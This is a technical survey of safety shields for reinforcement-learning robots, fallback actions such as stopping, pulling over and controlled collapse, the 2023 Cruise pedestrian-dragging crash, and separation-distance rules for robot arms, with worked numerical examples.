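Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before the agent starts to learn:

1. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic. It can refer to the past, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Software turns it into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks as much of the past as the requirement needs, such as how long the valve has been open.
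2. Engineers supply an abstract model with a limited number of states. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it must include everything the real surroundings might do.
3. Software treats the model as a game in which the robot picks actions and the surroundings pick the worst response. It looks for the *winning states*, from which the robot can stay safe forever whatever the surroundings do.
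4. In each winning state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

Suppose the model records a cart's distance from a wall in whole metres and its speed as 0, 1, 2 or 3 m per step. At each step the agent can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one. The cart then moves forward at its new speed and, if it is moving, may slip one metre further. It crashes if the distance reaches zero.

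The software starts with every state in which the cart hasn't crashed. In round 1 it removes the states from which a slip could cause a crash in the next step, whatever the agent does. In round 2 it removes the states from which a slip could force the cart into a state removed in round 1. It continues until a round removes nothing, which happens here in round 3.

| Speed | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Winning distances |
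|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 m or more |
| 1 | none | none | 1 m or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 m | none | 3 m or more |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 m | 4 and 5 m | 6 m or more |

At 5 m and speed 3, the agent can at best slow to speed 2. If the cart then slips, it ends up 2 m from the wall at speed 2, which is a lost state.

Now suppose the cart is 4 m from the wall at speed 1. If it stops, it stays at 4 m. If it keeps its speed, it will be 2 or 3 m away at speed 1, which are also winning states. If it speeds up to 2, it will be 1 or 2 m away at speed 2 and may no longer be able to stop in time. The shield therefore blocks "speed up", although that action could not cause a crash in the next step.

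The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it holds from the first random action. But it holds only if the model is accurate. If the real cart can slip two metres and the model assumes less, the shield allows some actions that drive the cart into the wall.

### Blocking before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide software for both in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their pre-shield works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of allowed actions, while their post-shield works with any algorithm. The post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement. The rule could be to always brake, to take the action with the lowest risk, or to take the safe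 action that the agent rates highest.

### When no action is completely safe

Suppose the cart could slip any distance, though long slips are very rare. Any movement might then end in a crash, so a strict shield would never let the cart move.

A *probabilistic shield* tolerates some risk. For each action, the software calculates the chance that the robot stays safe if it performs that action and then behaves as safely as possible. One simple rule allows an action if this chance is at least a set fraction of the best chance available. Suppose the cart is at a wet junction and has three options:

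| Action | Chance of staying safe | Risk | Safety at least 95% of the best | Risk at most twice the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 99% | 1% | allowed | allowed |
| Creep forward | 97% | 3% | allowed | blocked |
| Drive at full speed | 90% | 10% | blocked | blocked |

With a fraction of 0.95, the limit is 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%, so the cart may wait or creep.

The rule in the last column compares the actions' risks instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard *δ-shield*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.) The shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5, the limit here is 2%, so the cart may only wait.

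The risk rule is strict when a nearly safe action is available but allows large risks when every action is dangerous. If the safest action carried a 30% risk, the risk rule would allow actions with up to a 60% risk, while the rule based on the chance of staying safe would allow at most 33.5%. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit on risk. If no action meets the limit, their pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

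### How small risks add up

These rules judge one decision at a time. They assume that the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the agent may take another permitted risk. If each decision is 99% safe and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through 100 decisions is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For a robot to be 99% safe over 100 decisions, each decision must be about 99.99% safe. Heck and colleagues point out that δ-shields therefore do not guarantee safety over the whole task.

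They also prove that no shield can both enforce an overall risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In an example similar to theirs, a dispatcher sends a robot to corridor A or corridor B with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe detour and a shortcut with a 2% risk of a crash, and the overall limit is 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors has an overall risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 2%. When the robot is in A, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in B. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it allows the unsafe policy, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

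Heck and colleagues tested several compromises. A pessimistic shield treats choices it can't observe as the worst possible, and in their experiments it allowed no more than a strict shield. An optimistic shield treats those choices as the best possible and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. The most useful design adds permissions one at a time, from recorded or live decisions, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the example, it would allow the shortcut in whichever corridor came up first and block the shortcut in the other from then on. This shield is safe and allows much more than the pessimistic one, but it may need very many recorded decisions.

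Another solution is to make the agent declare its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a risk budget and states in advance how it will divide it among the situations that might come next. With a budget of 1%, the robot in the example could assign 2% to corridor A and nothing to B, because the average is still 1%. The paper includes a proof that this shield allows every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent now supplies the information that an ordinary shield lacks.

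### The data that a shield blocks

All these calculations need an accurate model, which a robot in a new building doesn't have. If the robot has performed an action 10 times without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as 26% per attempt (at 95% confidence). To show that the risk is below 1%, it would need about 300 trials without an accident. A shield that blocks the action until it is proven safe prevents the robot from running any of these trials.

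Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is somewhere between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks it, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. The cautious shield treats an action the robot has hardly tried the same way as one known to be dangerous.

Caution can make the robot less safe. In one of the simulated tasks, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. Early on, the agent found an imperfect way to do this and used it often, so the estimate of its risk became precise and looked low compared with the alternatives. The cautious shield then held the agent to this behaviour, although a safer one may have existed. Updating the shield more often made this worse. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000.

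Every workaround requires something to be in place beforehand, such as a small region already known to be safe, a trusted recovery controller, a simulator, or permission to take some risks. Most of the evidence comes from simulation.

### Growing a safe region outward

The robot can begin with settings known to be safe and try new ones only at the edge of that set. SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It assumes that similar settings give similar results.

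Suppose a cart has to take a corner as fast as possible while staying at least 10 cm from a shelf. At 1 m/s it clears the shelf by 40 cm. If each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the clearance by at most 8 cm, the cart can safely try any speed up to 1.37 m/s. It tries 1.3 m/s and measures 30 cm, so it can now safely try speeds up to 1.55 m/s. SafeOpt does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested setting and how uncertain the prediction is. It tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within the safety limit.

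*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, describes how researchers developed the idea. One group used it to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. Another added a check that the robot can return from each new place, since a ledge may be safe to stand on but impossible to climb back from. A third improved a controller and enlarged its estimated safe region at the same time.

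This approach can't reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. It also fails if the assumption of similarity is wrong, for example if the tyres suddenly lose their grip at 1.4 m/s. Zhou and colleagues add that the safe region may have to shrink when conditions change, and that the robot must stop exploring if no available trial looks safe.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build a shield from such a region. The agent learns inside the current region, and the software uses the data to propose a larger one. The software then tests the larger region on data that played no part in the learning, and accepts it only if it passes. Without the separate data, the software could choose a region that looks safe only by luck.

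They tried the shield on MountainCar, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They ran two learning algorithms 30 times each, and counted a run as safe only if the car never left the permitted range of positions and speeds during training:

| Algorithm | Safe runs, no shield | Safe runs, shield | Reached the goal, no shield | Reached the goal, shield |
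|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA (a relative of Q-learning) | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The researchers suggest that the shield hindered SARSA because the car needs large swings to reach the goal, and the shield restricts actions near the edge of the region. The difference of three runs could also be due to chance. Thirty safe runs out of 30 is a clear improvement, but it is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

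### Learning the model along the way

The *adaptive shield* of Brorholt and colleagues starts with a list of each action's possible outcomes, without their probabilities. The agent counts how often each outcome occurs. After every 1,000 episodes, the software turns the counts into a range for each probability and computes a new shield from the worst values in those ranges. At first every action looks unsafe, so the shield allows only the least risky ones.

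The agent ignores the shield when it explores, to collect data that the shield would otherwise block. In 5% of its decisions it picks at random from all the actions, including blocked ones, so it has a 64% chance of making at least one unchecked choice in a 20-step episode. When the researchers limited the random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new, and in two of the five tasks it missed better routes. The method gives up strict safety during training to get this data, which might be acceptable for a small robot in a padded room but not for one working near people.

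The researchers ran each configuration 100 times. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. After training, between 0% and 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the task. In the gravity task, the figure was about 4%, compared with 99.2% without a shield. The agent's average reward in that task was 30 with no shield, 20 with the shield that had the true probabilities, and 8 with the adaptive shield, so not knowing the probabilities lowered the reward by roughly 12.

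The results also depended on how many steps ahead the shield looked. In the gravity task, a longer lookahead made the agent safer and much less successful:

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In another task, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follow it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 100 steps or more.

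### Relying on a recovery policy

A shield can also allow an unfamiliar action if the robot can recover from it. This is the Simplex idea from earlier, but with a model that the robot learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield for which engineers supply a simple backup controller and a small region in which it is certain to keep the robot safe. Before each action, the software predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then handed control to the backup. The prediction is a series of regions, one for each later step, that should contain the robot's true state with very high probability. The shield allows the action if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the region the engineers supplied.

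Goodall gets an overall guarantee by adding up the risks of the individual steps. If a task has 1,000 steps and each has a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the total risk is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the risks are not independent.

In ten simulated tasks with five runs each, the shielded agent had stopped violating the safety rules by the end of training. It violated them early on because its learned model was not yet accurate, and the guarantee applies only once the model is accurate. Algorithms that only penalize violations often earned more reward but were less safe. In one obstacle-avoidance task, such an algorithm scored 34 and broke the safety rule in every test episode, while the shielded agent scored 23 and never broke it.

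The 100% safety score needs careful interpretation in the hardest task, where a one-legged simulated robot had to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned exactly the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, which suggests it hardly moved forward. The backup's region was too small for the shield to allow anything else.

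Some researchers train a backup policy instead of writing one by hand. In Recovery RL, a second policy learns to steer the robot away from states where it predicts a safety violation. This suits robots for which nobody can write a good backup. But the recovery policy also has to learn from experience, so it may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where an exploring robot needs it.

### Preparing for the worst plausible model

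A *robust shield* assumes that every unknown probability takes the worst value consistent with the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields that use a single best estimate of each probability. They tested both on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

The robust shields met the required level of safety whenever the software could build them. The shields based on best estimates often fell short when the number of samples was small or moderate, though they frequently earned more reward. With very few samples, the software sometimes couldn't build a robust shield because no policy was safe enough under the worst assumptions. As the number of samples grew, the reward under the robust shields came close to the reward with a known model. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time,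 so the results can't confirm a very low failure rate.

The samples came from a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Using a simulator avoids the problem of blocked data without solving it. It works only if the simulator produces each outcome about as often as the real world does, and a robot entering an unmapped building rarely has such a simulator.

### How a shield changes what the agent learns

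Suppose the agent proposes full speed, a post-shield makes the cart creep instead, and the cart earns one point. The learning algorithm should credit creeping with the point. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) lists two options for the blocked action, full speed. The algorithm can punish it or give it the same point. Punishment teaches the agent to stop proposing full speed. If full speed gets the point instead, the agent's estimate for it rises even though the cart never drove that fast, and the agent may keep proposing it indefinitely. A pre-shield avoids this choice because the agent can't propose a blocked action.

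A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent away from failures that teach it little. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations, while the unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where an opponent patrolled a fixed route and could catch the agent, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. These conditions favour a shield because the software generated the shield's model directly from the simulated world, which made the model accurate.

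Learning can also slow down, as it may have for SARSA on MountainCar. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, the reward dropped when the software updated the shield, because the agent suddenly had different actions to choose from. The reward recovered as the agent adapted.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent that never crashed while training with a shield may still have an unsafe policy. Goodall's trained policies had no violations with the shield but were unsafe without it. The same was true of the networks in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment when they had trained only on corrected commands.

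A pre-shield can lead the agent to prefer the actions that the shield blocked. Suppose the agent loses one point at every step and all its estimates start at zero. The estimates for the actions it tries fall below zero, while those for blocked actions stay at zero because the agent never tries them. If engineers then remove the shield, the agent chooses the previously blocked actions first because they have the highest estimates.

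Zhou and colleagues recommend that engineers record both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot performed. A robot that finishes 100 trips without an accident may have needed one correction or 10,000, and engineers can tell which only if they have the record of proposed actions.

Engineers can also add a shield only after training, as Könighofer notes. The agent can then explore freely in a simulator, but its policy may depend on actions that the shield blocks. Its reward could then drop, as happened after Brorholt and colleagues' updates, and an agent that has stopped learning would not recover.

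## What the robot does once overridden

When a shield has no safe action available, or a switching rule takes control away from the advanced controller, the robot carries out a fallback action. Designers assume this action is safe when they calculate which states are recoverable. A cart 1.8 m from a wall counts as recoverable because it can stop in time and its designer assumed that a stopped cart is safe. That assumption fails on a level crossing, where a train could hit the stopped cart.

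### Cutting power, braking and holding still

Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 calls stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. Each is safe only under certain conditions:

| Category | What happens | Safe only if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | it comes to rest quickly and stays put without power |
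| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then lose power | the motors and their controls work until it has stopped |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | the controls can hold it still for as long as anyone is near |

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the software or the motors, so it still works when both have failed. But the cart needs brakes that close automatically when the power is cut. Without them, a cart on a 5% ramp would reach about 3 m/s after rolling 10 m.

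Even with good brakes, cutting the power can be dangerous. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that each joint of an arm then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* says that a heavy machine keeps moving until friction overcomes inertia, which can cause or worsen injuries. The US standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision added category 1.

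Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* rules out category 2 for emergency stops, presumably because the motors still have power and a fault could set the machine moving again. Holding position works for a cart waiting for someone to cross the aisle, but an arm that has pinned a hand against a table would keep it pinned.

In some tasks, stopping immediately is unsafe. An arm that freezes while tipping a pan of hot oil will keep pouring. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore recommends that engineers approve in advance how the robot should exit each action. For the pan, that might mean turning it upright before stopping. Engineers can then test the robot by choosing random moments to withdraw its permission to act and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit.

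### Pulling over, landing and flying home

Vehicles often have to travel to a safer place before they stop. Their target state is called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

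Pulling over is safe if there is room at the kerb, the way there is clear, the steering and sensors still work, and nobody is touching the car or lying under it. Stopping in the lane depends on far fewer conditions, but other drivers have to see the car in time.

A drone can hold its position only while its battery lasts. Many drones are set to fly home if they lose contact with their operator. This works only if nothing tall stands in the way, the launch site is still free and the battery lasts. A headwind can easily make the battery run out before the drone gets home. With a 10 m/s wind behind it, a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s covers 3 km in two minutes, but flying back against the same wind takes ten minutes.

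Landing at once uses the least energy, but the drone needs information about what is below it. In September 2022, a delivery drone operated by Wing, a sister company of Google, made what Wing called a precautionary controlled landing near Brisbane, Australia. It landed on an overhead power line, and about 2,000 customers lost power.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise commissioned a law firm to investigate its handling of the crash and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman combined their reports into a single timeline:

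| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters a crosswalk ahead of the Cruise car and of a Nissan in the next lane |
| −7.7 | Cruise's software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
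| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

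Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable. Koopman disputes this, citing Exponent's finding that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. But the dragging was a separate event that began after the car had stopped.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the software moved the car again. After a collision, the Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. In its summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise adds that a mapping error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this.

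The software had data suggesting that its model of the scene might be wrong. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors at the moment of impact, but the software had been tracking her only seconds earlier and had braked for an object it treated as a possible person. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

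Either better perception or a more cautious fallback rule would have prevented the dragging. If the rule had been to stay still after any collision until somebody confirmed that the surroundings were clear, the software's mistake about which side of the car had been hit would not have mattered. Instead, the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is unambiguous. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* quotes Exponent as saying that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

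A much cruder monitor ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin. The software still had not recognized that a person was there, but it treated the slip as a fault and gradually stopped the car. Without this response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem. According to Cruise, a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The subsystem both classified the collision and chose the response, and the recall filing does not specify which function the update improved. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles.

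There were few real examples to design from. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five had ended in a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closes the investigation, notes that Cruise had by then stopped business operations and that none of its driving software was still in use on public roads.

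### Robots that fall when they stop

A two-legged robot balances by continually adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. Locking the joints helps only if the robot's weight happens to be over its feet.

The fall itself can be dangerous. Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. From a lean of 3°, the fall would take about 1.5 s, leaving a person beside it little time to notice and step away. Makers of humanoids told Mint that they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by one, but so far few of these robots work near people.

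Agility Robotics found early on that safety equipment can itself make a robot fall. Its *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company once used a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell over if communication with the controller failed. Agility's engineers then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which let the robot come to a controlled stop before losing power. Control Design recommends the same category for unstable loads that could tip over. Even with these changes, Agility kept its robots behind physical barriers.

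A category 1 stop works only if the robot can still control its legs. The German company Neura Robotics has designed a fallback for cases where it can't. If a knee joint stops responding, the company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, the company's founder told Mint, the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This *controlled collapse* keeps the robot from toppling sideways onto somebody a metre away, but it wouldn't protect a person's foot underneath. It also requires the remaining joints to work well enough to fold the robot up.

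Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or waits when it detects somebody at a distance, and can fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. A low, stable posture makes a category 0 stop less dangerous, because the robot has much less far to fall when its motors lose power.

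Kneeling takes time, and it requires free floor space and working knees. If a humanoid takes 1.5 s to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time. The robot must therefore detect the person from more than 2.1 m away to finish kneeling before they arrive, which may be impossible at a blind corner. Agility has not yet shown how its robot performs in everyday use, since customers are due to get early access only in the first half of 2027. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people and a bigger safety risk than similar machines on wheels. Some makers avoid the problem by building robots with a heavy wheeled base.

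An international standard in preparation, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that can fall when they lose power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, told ZDNet Korea that the experts chose this definition because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. The project was approved in May 2025, and the more than 120 experts involved, from 17 countries, aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to work out for themselves what counts as a safe stop for these robots, drawing on standards written mostly for machines that stay upright without power.

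### When a stopped robot is in the way

A driverless car that stops in a road may be safe for its passengers but keep an ambulance from reaching someone else. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

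NHTSA said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". It called the failures a functional insufficiency, meaning the design is inadequate even when every part works as intended. It told developers to focus on the problem immediately and present their solutions at meetings before the end of the month, and it threatened enforcement against those that left serious safety problems unsolved.

The letter describes two problems. A car that drives into an emergency scene needed an override and didn't get one, while a car that blocks an ambulance may have been overridden but carried out the wrong fallback action. If developers make their cars stop sooner whenever a scene looks strange, fewer cars will drive over fire hoses, but more will probably block responders. Stopping in the lane is a worse fallback than its average record suggests, because the fires and crashes that confuse a car's software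 are also where responders most need the road clear.

Pressure to clear the road can also lead to injuries. Before the October 2023 crash, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that Cruise cars obstructed emergency crews, and the press had widely covered a line of stranded cars that clogged one neighbourhood's streets. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. This is a guess about the designers' motives, but it would explain why the car waited only a twentieth of a second.

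First responders often need a stopped car to make a small movement, such as rolling back two metres or clearing a driveway. To do this safely, the car has to detect people close to its wheels and recognize what the responders want. A person on the scene or working remotely can sometimes make these judgements for the car, but remote staff can become overloaded, as they did when a blackout in San Francisco left driverless cars stopped in the streets.

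### Choosing among several fallbacks

A robot with several fallback actions can recover from more situations, like a cart that can still swerve when it is too late to brake. If *R*₁ is the set of states from which braking works and *R*₂ the set from which swerving works, the cart is recoverable anywhere in

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂

which contains every state that belongs to at least one of the sets. But this holds only if the cart picks an action that works where it is. If it brakes in a state from which only swerving would have worked, the larger recoverable region is of no use.

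Designers can use a table to assign a fallback to each kind of situation in advance. Digit 5 appears to work roughly this way, choosing its fallback mainly by distance. Cruise's software also worked roughly this way, choosing mainly by the type of collision. Tables are easy to inspect and fast to use, but they fail when the robot misclassifies its situation.

The software can instead simulate each available fallback from the current state and discard any that ends in an unsafe state, much as Black-Box Simplex checks its single backup plan. This handles situations that a table doesn't cover, but the simulation contains only what the robot has perceived. In the Cruise crash, a simulated pull-over would have looked safe because the software's model of the scene did not include the person under the car.

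A more cautious method lists the conditions the robot must confirm before using each fallback, and treats "unknown" as "no". A car that has hit something would then stay still, and pull over only if its sensors confirmed that nobody was underneath. The robot also needs a last resort that requires almost no information, in case it can confirm nothing.

How sure the robot has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, and suppose that dragging a person is *k* times as bad as blocking the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if

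*p* × *k* < 1 − *p*

or equivalently if *p* < 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 10,000, the car may move only if the probability is below about 1 in 10,000. No car could be that certain a twentieth of a second after hitting an unidentified object. If the car is blocking an ambulance with a dying patient, the two harms are closer. With *k* = 10, the limit rises to about 9%. Somebody has to choose these values, and a car that has misread the scene will apply the wrong one.

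This leads to the main objection to a larger choice of fallbacks, which is that it creates new ways to choose wrongly. Suppose that a car with only one fallback, stopping in its lane, causes harm in 2% of overrides. A car that also knows how to pull over would cause harm in only 0.5% of them if it always chose correctly. But suppose that it chooses wrongly in 5% of cases, and that 40% of wrong choices cause harm. The overall rate is then

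0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.5%

so the more capable car is more dangerous than the simple one. It becomes safer only if it chooses wrongly less than about 3.8% of the time. Engineers may find it hard to verify such a figure, because they need examples of the rare situations in which overrides happen.

The objection is strongest when the choice depends on the same sensors whose failure triggered the override or, as in the Cruise crash, on sensors the collision had impaired. But it doesn't justify using one fallback in every situation. A car that always stays where it stopped will sometimes block a fire station, and a humanoid whose only fallback is to cut its power will fall every time it is overridden.

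The time available matters as much as the number of options. A stopped car can usually wait a few seconds, gather more evidence and ask for help before it moves again. A drone with an almost empty battery or a humanoid that has started to topple can't wait, so engineers have to make most of the choice before deployment.

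## Fixed safety rules that conflict or misjudge a scene

Many overrides are fixed rules, such as "stop when a person comes within 1.2 m" or "stay out of closed lanes". A rule that is right in almost every scene can still be unsafe in a few. It may rest on an assumption that is false in those scenes, or the robot may have to break another safety rule to obey it.

### The separation distance around a robot arm

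Some factory robot arms work without a fence. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. The smallest gap the robot may allow while it moves is the *protective separation distance*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people:

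*S* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| *Sr* | distance the robot covers while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
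| *Ss* | distance the robot covers while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C*, *Zd*, *Zr* | how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.30 m |

The total is 1.19 m. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formula is now a requirement and not just advice, because the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes it in a normative annex.

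More than half of the 1.19 m comes from the assumed walking speed. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a related standard fixes this speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. The total rises to 1.35 m at 2.0 m/s, and would be 2.15 m for someone running at 4 m/s. If the robot starts to react when the runner is 1.19 m away, the two meet about a quarter of a second later, while the arm is still moving at 0.5 m/s.

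The rule can also fail when a person trips. If someone 1.75 m tall fell like a rigid pole, their head would move sideways at up to 2.8 m/s and land 1.75 m from their feet. A laser scanner at ankle height would mostly detect feet that had not moved, so a person standing at the permitted distance of 1.3 m could fall onto an arm that had not slowed down.

The formula is harder still to apply to walking humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride. If a stop took 1 s instead of 0.3 s, the distance allowed for the person's movement alone would rise from 0.64 m to 1.76 m.

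### What a larger distance costs

The obvious fix, assuming that everybody runs, can make the robot stop more often. Around a robot that stays in one spot, it enlarges the protected circle from about 4.4 m² to 14.5 m². People on a walkway 1.5 m from the robot would never enter the smaller circle, but each would walk 3.1 m through the larger one, stopping the robot for 1.9 s. If 200 people pass in an hour, the robot stands still for more than six minutes, or 11% of the time, not counting restart time. Himmelsbach and colleagues warn that lost efficiency makes companies less willing to accept such robots.

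Slowing the robot down also shortens the distance it needs. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm in the example needs only 0.79 m. The robots in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) therefore slow down gradually. They stop when a person enters an inner field and run at full speed when nobody is in the outer field. In between, their speed rises linearly with the person's distance. If the fields ended at 1.19 m and 2.19 m, a person at 1.69 m would halve the robot's speed. The paper also uses cameras to map where workers spend their time, then proposes new zones that use less time or space. Such a map represents ordinary shifts well but includes very few falls.

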